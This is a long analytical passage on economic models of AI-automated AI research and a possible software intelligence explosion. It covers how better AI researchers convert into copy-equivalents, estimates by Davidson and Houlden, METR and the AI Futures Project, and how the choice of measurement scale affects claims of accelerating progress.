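This channel doesn't need three of the four claims in the older argument. It doesn't need the ranking claim because all the AI researchers have the same ability. It doesn't need the design claim because they only have to make an existing model run on less compute, which takes skill but doesn't require them to design a successor more intelligent than themselves. It replaces the proportion claim with arithmetic, dividing a fixed amount of compute by the shrinking amount each copy needs. It still needs a weaker form of the range claim, in which efficiency must be able to double many more times but no system has to go far beyond human level.

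The threshold claim that takes their place is that AI can do every task in AI research at least as well as the people who now do it. This requires breadth more than exceptional skill, so a system that is superhuman at coding but cannot choose good experiments does not meet the threshold, however many copies the company runs. If many mediocre researchers cannot replace a genius, the standard for some tasks may have to be the best researcher rather than the average one.

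Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect AI to cross the threshold in AI research before most other work: the field is largely digital, and many of its results are easy to score. But Ord argues that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited effective compute. A computer can't easily check whether an idea deserves six months of a company's compute. So the copies channel doesn't assume that more effective compute keeps making AI researchers better, but effective compute, or some new method, must first make them good enough at everything.

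## Converting better AI researchers into an equivalent number of copies

When a company uses a better training method to get better AI researchers instead of more of them, the modeller has to decide how many copies of the old model each copy of the new one is worth. The same gain in training efficiency doubles research labour if the answer is two and raises it tenfold if the answer is ten.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make this decision more openly than most modellers. Their simulation begins when a company has AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. They guess that this makes software progress 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of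 AI progress happens in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years does. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

### Labour that doubles by definition

The central equation for labour is

L = d × S

where S is the level of software and d is a constant. It looks like a claim that somebody could test, but it is true by definition. As in Davidson's model with Hadshar and MacAskill, software doubles whenever an improvement speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of copies would.

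Davidson and Houlden use p for the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of copies doubles, and their median for p is 0.3. Doubling the number of copies therefore speeds up progress by only about 23%, and any gain in ability that speeds up progress by the same amount counts as one doubling of software.

Suppose a company doubles its training efficiency, trains a better model, and finds that research speeds up as much as it would have with four times as many copies. S has then doubled twice, and so has L. If the better model turns out to be worth only 1.5 times as many copies, S and L both rise by a factor of 1.5. No result could make L and S come apart. The two outcomes differ in how far S rises when training efficiency doubles, and that is the labour elasticity θ under another name. With A for training efficiency, as before,

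S = A^θ

So the factual claim is in θ, which acts as an exchange rate between training efficiency and copies.

The new units also change how difficult research appears to be. Rewriting the growth equation for S instead of A replaces β, the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, with β/θ. If θ is 2, ideas seem to get harder to find only half as quickly, although the research itself hasn't changed. For the same reason, what Davidson and Houlden call r is θ × r in the notation used so far, and progress accelerates if that product is above 1.

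### Where the exchange rate comes from

Davidson and Houlden set θ to 2. They support this in one sentence, citing toy machine-learning experiments that suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest about 2.5. They put more weight on the experiments. A footnote explains the arithmetic and links to a working document for the underlying estimates.

According to the footnote, each figure is the sum of two parts. The first, N, is the number of times a model's output per unit of running compute doubles when its effective training compute doubles. The second is always 0.5, because doubling training efficiency also lets the company run the resulting model on about 1.4 times less compute, which is half a doubling. Subtracting the 0.5 leaves an N of 1.2 for the experiments and 2.0 for the human studies, so doubling a model's effective training compute would make it 2.3 times as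 productive on the first estimate and four times as productive on the second.

The 0.5 comes from a 2022 DeepMind paper on the best way to spend a training budget. It found that developers should increase model size and training data equally. If a method halves the model size needed for a given ability, it should therefore cut the compute for running the model by a factor of two and for training it by a factor of four. Davidson and Houlden note that this reasoning applies only when the savings come from smaller models. Other improvements often speed up training and running by similar amounts.

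Researchers can measure something like N in experiments where a program can make up for less training by using more compute when it runs. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* identifies the crucial quantity as how many orders of magnitude of running compute a developer can give up for each extra order of magnitude of training compute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), for example, trained AlphaZero on the board game Hex and found a simple trade-off between the two kinds of compute. If a player with ten times the training needed only a fifteenth of the running compute to play equally well, N would be about 1.2, because fifteen is about 10^1.2, and adding 0.5 would give 1.7.

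It is doubtful how far a result from a game like Hex applies to AI research, where feedback is rarely as quick and clear as a win or a loss. The discussion of the Hex experiments suggests that each player may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that whoever picks the better strategy wins. If so, a weak player can catch up with a strong one by drawing more strategies, so quantity can replace quality. But the exchange rate is supposed to measure whether this is also true of research. The smooth results may also be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules, as the paper points out. And the extra compute lets one player think for longer, which isn't the same as employing more researchers.

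An estimate based on human productivity requires first placing a doubling of effective compute on the scale of differences between people, then measuring how much more the people at the higher point produce. Data exist for the second step, at least in some occupations. The first is mostly guesswork, since nobody has trained the same person with different amounts of compute. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and Houlden make a rough calculation that equates doubling the computation in a human lifetime of learning with about 30 IQ points. Ten doublings would then be 300 points, far outside the range in which anyone has compared IQ with output.

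People's output also differs for reasons other than ability. A well-known scientist gets better students, more money and more compute, all of which raise output. Copies of a better model would share the same chips as the copies they replaced, which suggests that human studies could overstate N. They could also understate it, because people differ much less from one another than successive generations of AI do.

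So neither kind of evidence involves AI systems doing AI research. The adopted value of 2 is a reasonable compromise between the two figures, but the fact that both are around 2 isn't strong confirmation, because applying either one to that case requires a large extrapolation.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden reach their median in five steps. They start with a historical r of 1.4 for computer vision (software that interprets images) and multiply it by their exchange rate of 2 to get 2.8. They then raise this to about 4 because the historical figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting.

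Davidson and Houlden then reduce the figure three times. They first lower it to 3, because the number of experiments a company can run will stop growing if its stock of chips does. They lower it again, to 1.7, because researchers have benefited from ever larger computers, each of which offered easy discoveries nobody had yet looked for. For this step they multiply by 9/16, the ratio between two estimates of how many months training efficiency takes to double. Finally, they assume that returns decline steadily to zero over the next ten orders of magnitude of improvement, and they expect the industry to use up three of the ten by 2030. This lowers the figure to 1.2.

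Only the multiplication by 2 converts better AI researchers into an equivalent number of copies. The last step subtracts three tenths of the number before it, or 0.5 in the original calculation. The other steps are also proportional, so replacing the 2 with another exchange rate, θ, gives a final figure of about 0.6 × θ. The table gives this reference's own calculation. Its last column assumes that the uncertainty stays as wide as in the original, where the true value could be three times higher or lower than the median.

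| θ | Basis for this value | θ × r | Chance that progress accelerates at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research labour proportional to effective compute | 0.6 | 27% |
| 1.7 | Toy experiments | 1.0 | 51% |
| 2 | Value that Davidson and Houlden adopt | 1.2 | 58% |
| 2.5 | Human productivity studies | 1.5 | 68% |

Progress accelerates at the median only if θ is above about 1.67. The toy experiments, which Davidson and Houlden trust more, give a value almost exactly at that threshold. If θ is 1, the value many other models use, the same reasoning implies that progress slows.

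The exchange rate also affects the initial speed of software improvement. Davidson and Houlden think training efficiency has recently doubled about every six months. They count each of those doublings as about two doublings of software, so they use a doubling time of three months for software. With their median for every other quantity, three years' worth of AI progress takes about ten months if θ is 2 and more than two years if θ is 1, by this reference's own calculation. Both cases start with the same eightfold boost, but in the slower one most of it wears off before the three years' worth of progress is complete.

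### Leaving better researchers out

Davidson and Houlden consider their exchange rate speculative, so they also estimate r without it, counting only improvements that let models run on less compute. They start again from 1.4 and reduce it to about 1, because each doubling of training efficiency may bring only half a doubling of efficiency in running the model. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that shrink a finished model, such as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1 and that this range is broadly consistent with their main estimate of 1.2.

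However, the efficiency-only estimate leaves out all three downward adjustments. Those adjustments lowered the main figure by 70%, from about 4 to 1.2. The same proportional reduction would lower the efficiency-only range from 1–2 to 0.3–0.6.

The full reduction may be too severe. Davidson and Houlden say that a shortage of compute for experiments matters much less for improvements made after training, and shrinking a finished model is one such improvement. The fixed amount of hardware may also matter less. But the bottom of the range is 1, so any reduction takes it below the threshold, and the top stays above 1 only if the adjustments together remove less than half. In this model, the copies channel probably doesn't produce acceleration on its own. The median forecast of an accelerating explosion depends on the assumption that better AI researchers are worth many extra copies.

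Davidson's forecasts have depended on this too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes an older estimate of Davidson's in an *Appendix* on how algorithmic improvements translate into labour. Davidson put the chance of an explosion based on efficiency alone at about 50%. He raised it to about 85% when he included gains in ability, with an initial r of about 3, and later lowered it to 65% because of other considerations.

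### Other values for the same conversion

Chan and colleagues set θ to 1 and still expect progress to accelerate. Their r is about 1.4, almost the same as Davidson and Houlden's starting value, but Chan and colleagues apply none of the reductions. They discuss one reason to lower r, which is that rising compute may have made past software research look more productive than it was, but they also mention reasons why r could be higher, and they leave the number as it is.

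The two papers therefore reach similar results, 1.4 and 1.2, for different reasons. Combining Chan and colleagues' exchange rate with Davidson and Houlden's other adjustments gives 0.6, while using the higher exchange rate with no other adjustments gives 2.8. Chan and colleagues call it frustrating that nobody knows how a measure of software should weigh efficiency against ability, and the gap between 0.6 and 2.8 shows how much the answer matters.

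*Rebooting the singularity*, another paper that Davidson co-wrote, also treats θ as 1 by default. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that AI systems need exponentially more compute to achieve steady gains in accuracy. Davidson's co-author replied that extra AI researchers would work on different tasks, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. He imagined copying Ava, a talented engineer at a leading company. Her copies would bring no new background, but they could retrain. A company that hired ordinary engineers instead would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. He concluded that a value of 1 is approximately right, though not a conceptual truth.

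The example of Ava is a good argument that copying a strong researcher is valuable. However, every copy of Ava has the same ability, so the example provides little evidence about θ in this channel, which depends on how many Avas a better researcher would replace.

Greenblatt's *Appendix* works out the conversion in more detail. He guesses that the effort needed to double algorithmic efficiency at the frontier could instead cut the cost of running an existing model by a factor of 2.38, or 2^1.25. Cheaper models also tend to be smaller and therefore faster, and he assumes that speed rises by the cube root of the factor by which cost falls. He discounts extra copies, but not extra speed, because copies duplicate some of each other's work. On these assumptions, research output exactly doubles when algorithmic efficiency doubles. He calls the exact match a coincidence and raises the exponent relating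 output to efficiency from 1 to about 1.1, to allow for work aimed directly at speed or at the quality of each token.

Greenblatt measures output in research speed, after discounting for duplicated effort. Converted to copy-equivalents, an exponent of 1 becomes a θ of about 1.4. But the calculation that gives 1 includes no gain in ability, so it supports the copies channel rather than the one from better researchers. It also depends heavily on the value of 1.25, which Greenblatt thinks could plausibly be anything from 0.5 to 2. Davidson and Houlden's efficiency-only estimate uses a range of 0.5 to 1 for a similar quantity, so the two sources disagree even about the part of the problem that doesn't involve better researchers.

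Davidson and Houlden also cite an estimate by Greenblatt, who guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute would give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. He compares the gain in ability to moving up eight orders of magnitude in the ranking of a profession. Davidson and Houlden take the median technical employee of a leading AI company to be about the thousandth best in the world, three orders of magnitude below the top. The gain is then about 2.7 times the gap between that employee and the world's best.

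This guess can be used to check whether a given θ is believable. If θ is 1, a millionfold increase in effective compute is worth a million copies. Greater numbers and speed account for a factor of 4,000, so the gain in ability has to account for the remaining factor of 250. Spread evenly over 2.7 gaps, that makes one top researcher worth about 8 median ones. If θ is 2, the increase is worth a trillion copies, so the gain in ability has to account for a factor of 250 million, and one top researcher is worth about 1,400 median ones. These figures are this reference's own calculations and are only as reliable as Greenblatt's guess.

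A ratio of 1,400 is less extreme than it looks, because with p at 0.3, having 1,400 times as many copies makes progress only about nine times as fast. So a θ of 2 implies that a company would progress about nine times as fast if all its median researchers became as good as the best one, and a θ of 1 implies about twice as fast. For a company whose compute stays the same, nine times seems high and twice seems rather low. People who work in the field could have an informed opinion about this speedup, but probably not about the exchange rate itself.

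### When no number of copies is enough

Measuring a better model's ability as a number of copies of a weaker model assumes that enough copies can always match the better one. But a million people who can't follow a proof will not find the mistake in it. If some parts of AI research are like that, no number of copies of the weaker model is equivalent to the better one.

The growth equation can't represent this situation. In the equation, progress rises without limit as copies are added, so some number of old copies always matches a better model. If a new model would make research ten times as fast, the company could match it with about 2,150 times as many copies of the old model when p is 0.3. It would need 46 times as many when p is 0.6, and about 4.6 million times as many when p is 0.15. All three values of p are within Davidson and Houlden's range, and the new model is equally good in every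 case. A better model is worth more copies when additional copies are less useful. If copies stop helping, at the kind of ceiling that Trammell describes for Epoch AI, the number becomes infinite.

Davidson and Houlden keep the exchange rate at 2 whatever the value of p. They draw r and p independently in their simulation, and justify this by arguing that the best evidence is about r itself. That argument is reasonable for the historical figure of 1.4, which compares growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. But it doesn't obviously apply to the exchange rate, because how many copies a better model is worth depends on what the copies can do.

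This problem could lead the models to underestimate the gains from better AI. Suppose any number of copies of the current AI model can make research at most five times as fast, while a model trained with twice the effective compute makes it ten times as fast. At an exchange rate of 2, the new model counts as four copies of the old one, but no number of copies could replace it. Chan and colleagues have this possibility in mind when they suggest that setting θ to 1 may undervalue gains in ability.

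It could also make them too bold. Suppose the next large gain in training efficiency depends on an idea that the current model is unable to have. In the equation, 20 million copies of that model keep making progress. In reality, they might use up every improvement within their reach and stall before producing the better model that could have had the idea. Assigning a high value to ability wouldn't help the company then, because it would have no way to get that better model.

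Some research also benefits more from additional researchers than from better ones. If a team has to test 10,000 combinations of settings, a better researcher might skip some of the tests, but twice as many researchers can run twice as many tests at once if there is enough compute. For such work, θ could be well below 1. A single exchange rate averages over all these tasks, and the average would change as AI finished the easier ones.

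Davidson and Houlden expect their model to underestimate the chance of both very fast and very slow outcomes. It leaves out the possibility that superhuman AI finds qualitatively new ways to make progress, and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation.

### What this channel keeps of the older argument

All four claims of the older argument reappear once the company trains better models. Davidson and Houlden make the ranking claim explicit by representing AI capabilities as "an abstract scalar", a single number for how good a system is at AI research, which is all that Chalmers's version of the argument requires.

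The design claim is also necessary. The exchange rate includes it implicitly, since an improvement that did nothing for AI research would have a θ of zero.

The proportion claim is that θ × r is at least 1. In the copies channel, θ came from arithmetic. Here it comes from games and comparisons between people. Those sources suggest a range of values for θ, and the median result changes from slowing down to speeding up within that range.

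Davidson and Houlden rely on a weaker form of the range claim than Good or Chalmers needed. They assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving ability as much as it has in recent years, but that the returns to research shrink with every doubling. They put the limit, where returns reach zero, somewhere between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated system. With their median values, θ × r falls from 1.2 to 1 after about two orders of magnitude. The acceleration therefore requires the exchange rate to hold for roughly a hundredfold improvement. After that, software keeps getting better, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

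## Models that break research ability into separate parts

Davidson and Houlden describe AI software with a single number, so their model doesn't distinguish between writing code faster and choosing better experiments. Other models divide research into tasks or skills, with AI improving at a different rate in each. None of these models has a variable for intelligence. They may not depend on the older idea of self-improving intelligence, or they may only divide it among several equations.

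### Counting the tasks AI can do

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers run the report's equations with their own numbers.

Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks. It needs estimates of the effective compute at which AI could do all of them, and of the gap between that level and the level at which AI could do 20% of them. As effective compute crosses the gap, AI takes over more tasks. The share of tasks AI has taken over and the compute for running AI and experiments together determine the amount of research. The model then uses a version of Jones's growth equation to calculate how much that research improves software, which raises effective compute again.

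Davidson based the compute requirement for full automation on estimates of how much it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his settings gave a date of 2040 for AI that can do almost everything. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and newer figures move his model's date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

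Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies the same idea to the whole economy. Between the point where automation begins to rise and the point where it is complete, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(E / E₀) / log(T / E₀)

E is effective compute, f₀ is the share at the start, E₀ is the level at which the share begins to rise, and T is the level at which it reaches 100%. If f₀ is 10%, E₀ is 10^30 and T is 10^35, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 18 percentage points to the share. Epoch AI uses a range of values for the trade-off between training and running compute. At one end, running a model with 100 times as much compute extends its abilities as far as ten times the training compute would, but the model still can't do some tasks however long it runs.

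Once AI can do a task, *GATE* converts the compute assigned to that task into a number of "digital workers", as in the copies channel. More training can reduce the compute needed to run hard tasks, but it never makes the work better than a person's. In *GATE*, greater ability mostly means being able to do more kinds of task.

This automation affects AI research indirectly, by making the economy richer, and some of the extra money pays for software research. Davidson's model is more relevant here because AI takes over the research tasks themselves.

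Very little evidence determines the curve. Epoch AI chooses f₀ so that the model reproduces the share of the economy now spent on compute. The gap comes from Davidson, and is so uncertain that Epoch AI lets users try a wide range of values. Epoch AI uses a straight line between the two points for convenience, and any other curve would work in the model. The AI Futures Project reports that *GATE* gives a date of 2034 with its median settings.

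*GATE* also orders its tasks from 0 to 1 by the effective compute they need, so a system that can do task 0.6 can do every task below it. Real systems with uneven strengths don't fit this ordering. However many tasks the model contains, it still ranks systems on a single scale, as the older argument does.

### Separate curves for coding and judgement

The AI Futures Model separates coding from what its developers call "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. "Judgement" is a plainer word for it. The central relationship is

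research output = judgement × rate of experiments

The rate of experiments depends on coding labour and on the compute available to run them. Coding and judgement both improve with effective compute, but along different curves.

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve against the logarithm of effective compute. The developers set the ceiling at 105% so that the curve passes 100% instead of approaching it forever. AI coders keep getting more efficient after that, but the gains matter less and less because the company still has to wait for its chips to run experiments.

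Judgement has no such ceiling near the human range. Each tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI up by a fixed number of standard deviations on the scale of human researchers, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. In the original version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. Together these assumptions make judgement a power of effective compute:

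judgement = constant × E^m

In the growth equation, m replaces λθ. The median value of m is 0.248, and the median for β is 0.315. A doubling of effective compute therefore improves judgement by 19%, but keeping software improving at the same rate takes 24% more research effort. If only judgement improved, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last. The equivalent of θ × r is 0.79, compared with 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's model. Because the uncertainty is wide, judgement alone still produces acceleration in 38% of the simulations.

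The evidence for the coding curve has changed since December 2025. At first it came from METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters extended the trend to the horizon at which they thought AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, but nobody knows what that horizon is. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The benchmark may also overstate AI's ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

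By August the forecasters preferred "coding uplift", or how many times faster engineers work with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses it in a simple forecast. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and thinks AI could replace the coding staff at an uplift of 20. Reaching 20 would take a little over four doublings, or until May 2028. Estimates in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but a METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2. METR considers its result too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

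The judgement curve rests on less evidence. Its slope originally came from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. Eli Lifland raised his slope from 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace after seeing an evaluation that P-Zero Research had not yet published. Brendan Halstead uses 2.69 and Kokotajlo uses 3. Halstead also mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research judgement, though only on tasks with verifiable answers.

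The forecast dates have moved much earlier in a year. Kokotajlo's median date for replacing the coding staff went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, then to January 2030. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They kept the model, selected the simulations that matched the new figure, and got a median of February 2027.

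A failure that large is a reason to doubt the model's curves, but we can't tell from the new figure which curve was wrong, because it measures the company's total speed. Faster coding, better judgement or more experiments could all have raised it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If he is right, selecting simulations in which AI ability explains all of the 1.7 will overstate how fast that ability is rising.

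### A model without superhuman judgement

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, was hard to understand and too sensitive to the time-horizon trend. Changing one assumption about whether that trend bends upwards could move the predicted date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026, after about 15 hours of work, he published a model with eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

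The model has no separate variable for judgement, and AI never quite reaches full automation. Its function for research output is

research output = (H / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

H is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute contribute. People do only the tasks that AI can't, and AI does the rest so fast that those tasks never delay the work. When f is 90%, the effective number of researchers is ten times H, the same limit as in Thorstad's bottleneck example.

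The share f follows an S-curve against the logarithm of effective compute. With a little algebra, the multiplier on human labour becomes

1 / (1 − f) = 1 + (E / E½)^v

E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v controls how steep the S-curve is. When E is far above E½, the 1 is negligible, so research labour is approximately a power of effective compute, and the exponent v is the labour elasticity θ. This model contains only a list of tasks and an S-curve, yet it gives the same rule as the models with a single research ability. METR's range for v is about 0.24 to 0.67, well below the values of 1 and 2 in those models.

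For software progress to accelerate on fixed chips, α × v has to be greater than β. METR's highest values for α and v give a product of about 0.23, and its lowest value for β is 0.3, so progress slows in every simulation unless compute or staff keeps growing. METR attributes this to the S-curve and the lack of a judgement variable, but the ranges also matter, because with a larger v and a smaller β the same equations would produce acceleration without AI reaching full automation.

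The median forecast is nevertheless that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, without a software intelligence explosion. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output. Much of this growth comes from compute, which the model assumes will increase 2.6 times each year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

Kwa calls the parameters educated guesses. He assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research in January 2026, and that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. His two main uncertainties are how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks and how to measure algorithmic progress. He doubts that anyone could test the model on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

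### One driver, several abilities

In all three designs, effective compute alone determines what AI can do, and those abilities, combined with people and chips, determine research output. In these models, a new training method can't make AI better at coding and worse at judgement, because both rise with effective compute. For a given supply of people and chips, a modeller could replace the separate parts with one rising curve from effective compute to research output and get the same forecast. In Chalmers's terms, coding and judgement would be correlated abilities, and effective compute would still be the capacity that amplifies itself.

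In August the AI Futures Project called the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught". Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, in place of effective compute. But the project's model calculates this score from the logarithm of effective compute using a fixed formula, so capability in the model still depends on effective compute.

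The best reply is that a single driver doesn't guarantee the proportionate gain that Good's and Chalmers's arguments need. A modeller who treats abilities separately has to calculate the gain from each one's slope and ceiling, and the gain may be less than proportionate.

Suppose a company's chips stay fixed, and each experiment takes three days of coding and one day of computing. Each doubling of effective compute halves the coding time but not the computing time, so experiments can never run more than four times as fast as at the start. Each doubling also improves judgement by 19% and raises the effort needed for the same rate of progress by 25%. Both figures are close to the medians in the AI Futures Model. Every figure in the table is relative to the start, and the last column is the growth rate of software efficiency.

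| Effective compute | Speed of experiments | Value of each experiment | Effort needed | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 128 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,024 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 2.5 |

Progress speeds up until effective compute has risen about 40-fold, then slows down, even though AI is still getting better at both coding and judgement. A forecaster who saw only the first doubling and treated research ability as a single power of effective compute would expect progress to be 68 times as fast by the last row, when it is actually 2.5 times as fast. If judgement improved by 32% with each doubling instead of 19%, progress would keep accelerating despite the limit on coding.

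Splitting research ability into separate parts can turn an explosion into a temporary speedup, which the word "always" in Chalmers's thesis rules out. A model with one ability could produce the same slowdown if its labour elasticity fell as software improved. But separate parts give a reason for the slowdown, and researchers can measure coding and judgement separately before overall growth slows.

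The result depends on how finely the modeller divides the abilities. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) splits judgement into "transfer", the share of a small experiment's gain that survives in a large training run, and "validity", how well the company's measurements reflect what it really wants. AI can learn transfer from repeated feedback, but validity is harder to check and may require tests in the real world. If both improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI in the model surpasses top experts at almost everything in June 2027. If validity improves by only 0.5, this happens in February 2029. The 0.5 is an assumption, so the delay shows how sensitive the model is to that rate and isn't evidence about AI itself.

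Validity rises slowly in that model, but still with general AI progress. Breaking with the older premise would require an ability that depends on something other than that progress. Halstead suggests that reliability and alignment (whether AI does what people intend) might not improve as quickly as technical skill, and could become the bottleneck for automated coding. Tadepalli describes a similar argument about abilities outside AI research, where progress may depend on collecting new data. If good research judgement also came mainly from experience of long projects, a company might have to wait for those projects to finish, however much effective compute it had. Two AI models with the same effective compute could then do the work of very different numbers of researchers.

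## Whether the choice of scale changes the result

The proportion claim requires that a designer that is 10% better can build something at least 10% better. A ranking can't support this comparison of ratios, because it shows which of two systems is better but not by how much. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, somebody would still have to decide which numbers to give them. He thinks this problem is much less widely recognised than the problem of defining intelligence.

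*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies AI measurements by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. If scores only rank systems, 1, 10 and 500 mean the same as 1, 2 and 3. On the Celsius scale, differences also have meaning, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is arbitrary. Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as length.

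### Linear and exponential progress in chess

Ord's example is the Elo rating, which measures skill at chess. Each rating reflects a more basic number, the player's strength. If one player has three times the strength of another, the odds that the first will beat the second are 3 to 1. Elo is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

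Suppose a chess program gains 400 Elo points every decade. Its progress in Elo is linear, but every 400 points multiplies its odds of beating its original version by ten. After 30 years those odds have gone from even to 1,000 to 1, so its progress is exponential when measured by the odds.

The choice matters because Thorstad and others cite linear progress in chess as evidence against an intelligence explosion. A post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, noted that computers' Elo ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. CITP's later *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) acknowledges that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, but argues that Elo is the natural measure of skill at chess. Ord considers strength more fundamental, and isn't sure there is a fact about which measure is more natural. Strength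 can also give odd results, since the best chess programs would never lose to a person, but we might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess, as Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability*.

General measures of AI have the same problem. METR's time horizon at 50% reliability was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that, measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings from one minute, Opus 4.5 had reached 8.2 doublings and the update added 1.3.

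### Proportionate gains on one scale only

Suppose that A measures intelligence and that every system can design one with twice its own A. A system with an A of 16 designs one with an A of 32, and a system with an A of 4 designs one with an A of 8. The first designer has four times the A of the second, and the systems they design differ by the same factor, so the gain is proportionate, as Chalmers requires.

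On scale B, the base-2 logarithm of A, the same designers score 4 and 2, and the systems they build score 5 and 3. The better designer scores twice as high as the other, but the system it builds scores only 1.67 times as high as the other's. So the proportion claim is false on this scale, although it was true when the same systems were measured by A.

Claims about acceleration can change in the same way. Ord imagines a measure, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, A rises roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential. The natural logarithm of A rises as 0.05t², so its growth rate is 2/t, which falls from 20% a month in month 10 to 10% in month 20.

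A defender of the older argument could choose a scale on which the gains are proportionate, but that would make it harder to meet Chalmers's further requirement that the self-amplifying capacity also correlate with abilities we care about. If the numbers grow explosively only because the chosen scale is exponential, they may correspond to modest gains in other abilities.

### Claims that hold on many scales

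Ord finds that choosing between A and its logarithm doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity by a certain date. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either rises without limit, the other does too. If one reaches infinity by a certain date, the other must too.

For example, suppose that

dA/dt = A²

The time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/A² from its starting value A₀ upwards, which is 1/A₀. If B is the natural logarithm of A, then

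dB/dt = (1/A) × dA/dt = A = e^B

The time B takes to reach infinity is the integral of e^(−B) from B₀ upwards, which is e^(−B₀), or 1/A₀, the same as for A. Growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time may not stay faster than exponential when the scale changes, as the e^(0.05t²) example shows.

This result is less useful than it looks, because few if any forecasters expect AI to reach infinity on any measure. Ord also notes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out such growth, because growth can be slow in one range and much faster in the next. Progress that accelerates for a while and then levels off is much more plausible, but whether it counts as accelerating can depend on the scale.

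Comparing times avoids this difficulty. If AI gets a company in one year to a level it would otherwise have reached in ten, that is true on every scale, because the comparison only requires knowing which systems are equally good. Davidson and Houlden state their forecasts this way. But nobody has seen what ten more years at the old pace would produce, so a modeller has to project it, usually by assuming that effective compute doubles a constant number of times each year.

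A smooth change of scale also can't create or remove a sudden change of pace, because it stretches the progress just before a given date and just after it by the same factor. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes such a change in OpenAI's data. Since early 2026, its models' error in predicting text from the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that AI developers use this kind of error to compare their progress.

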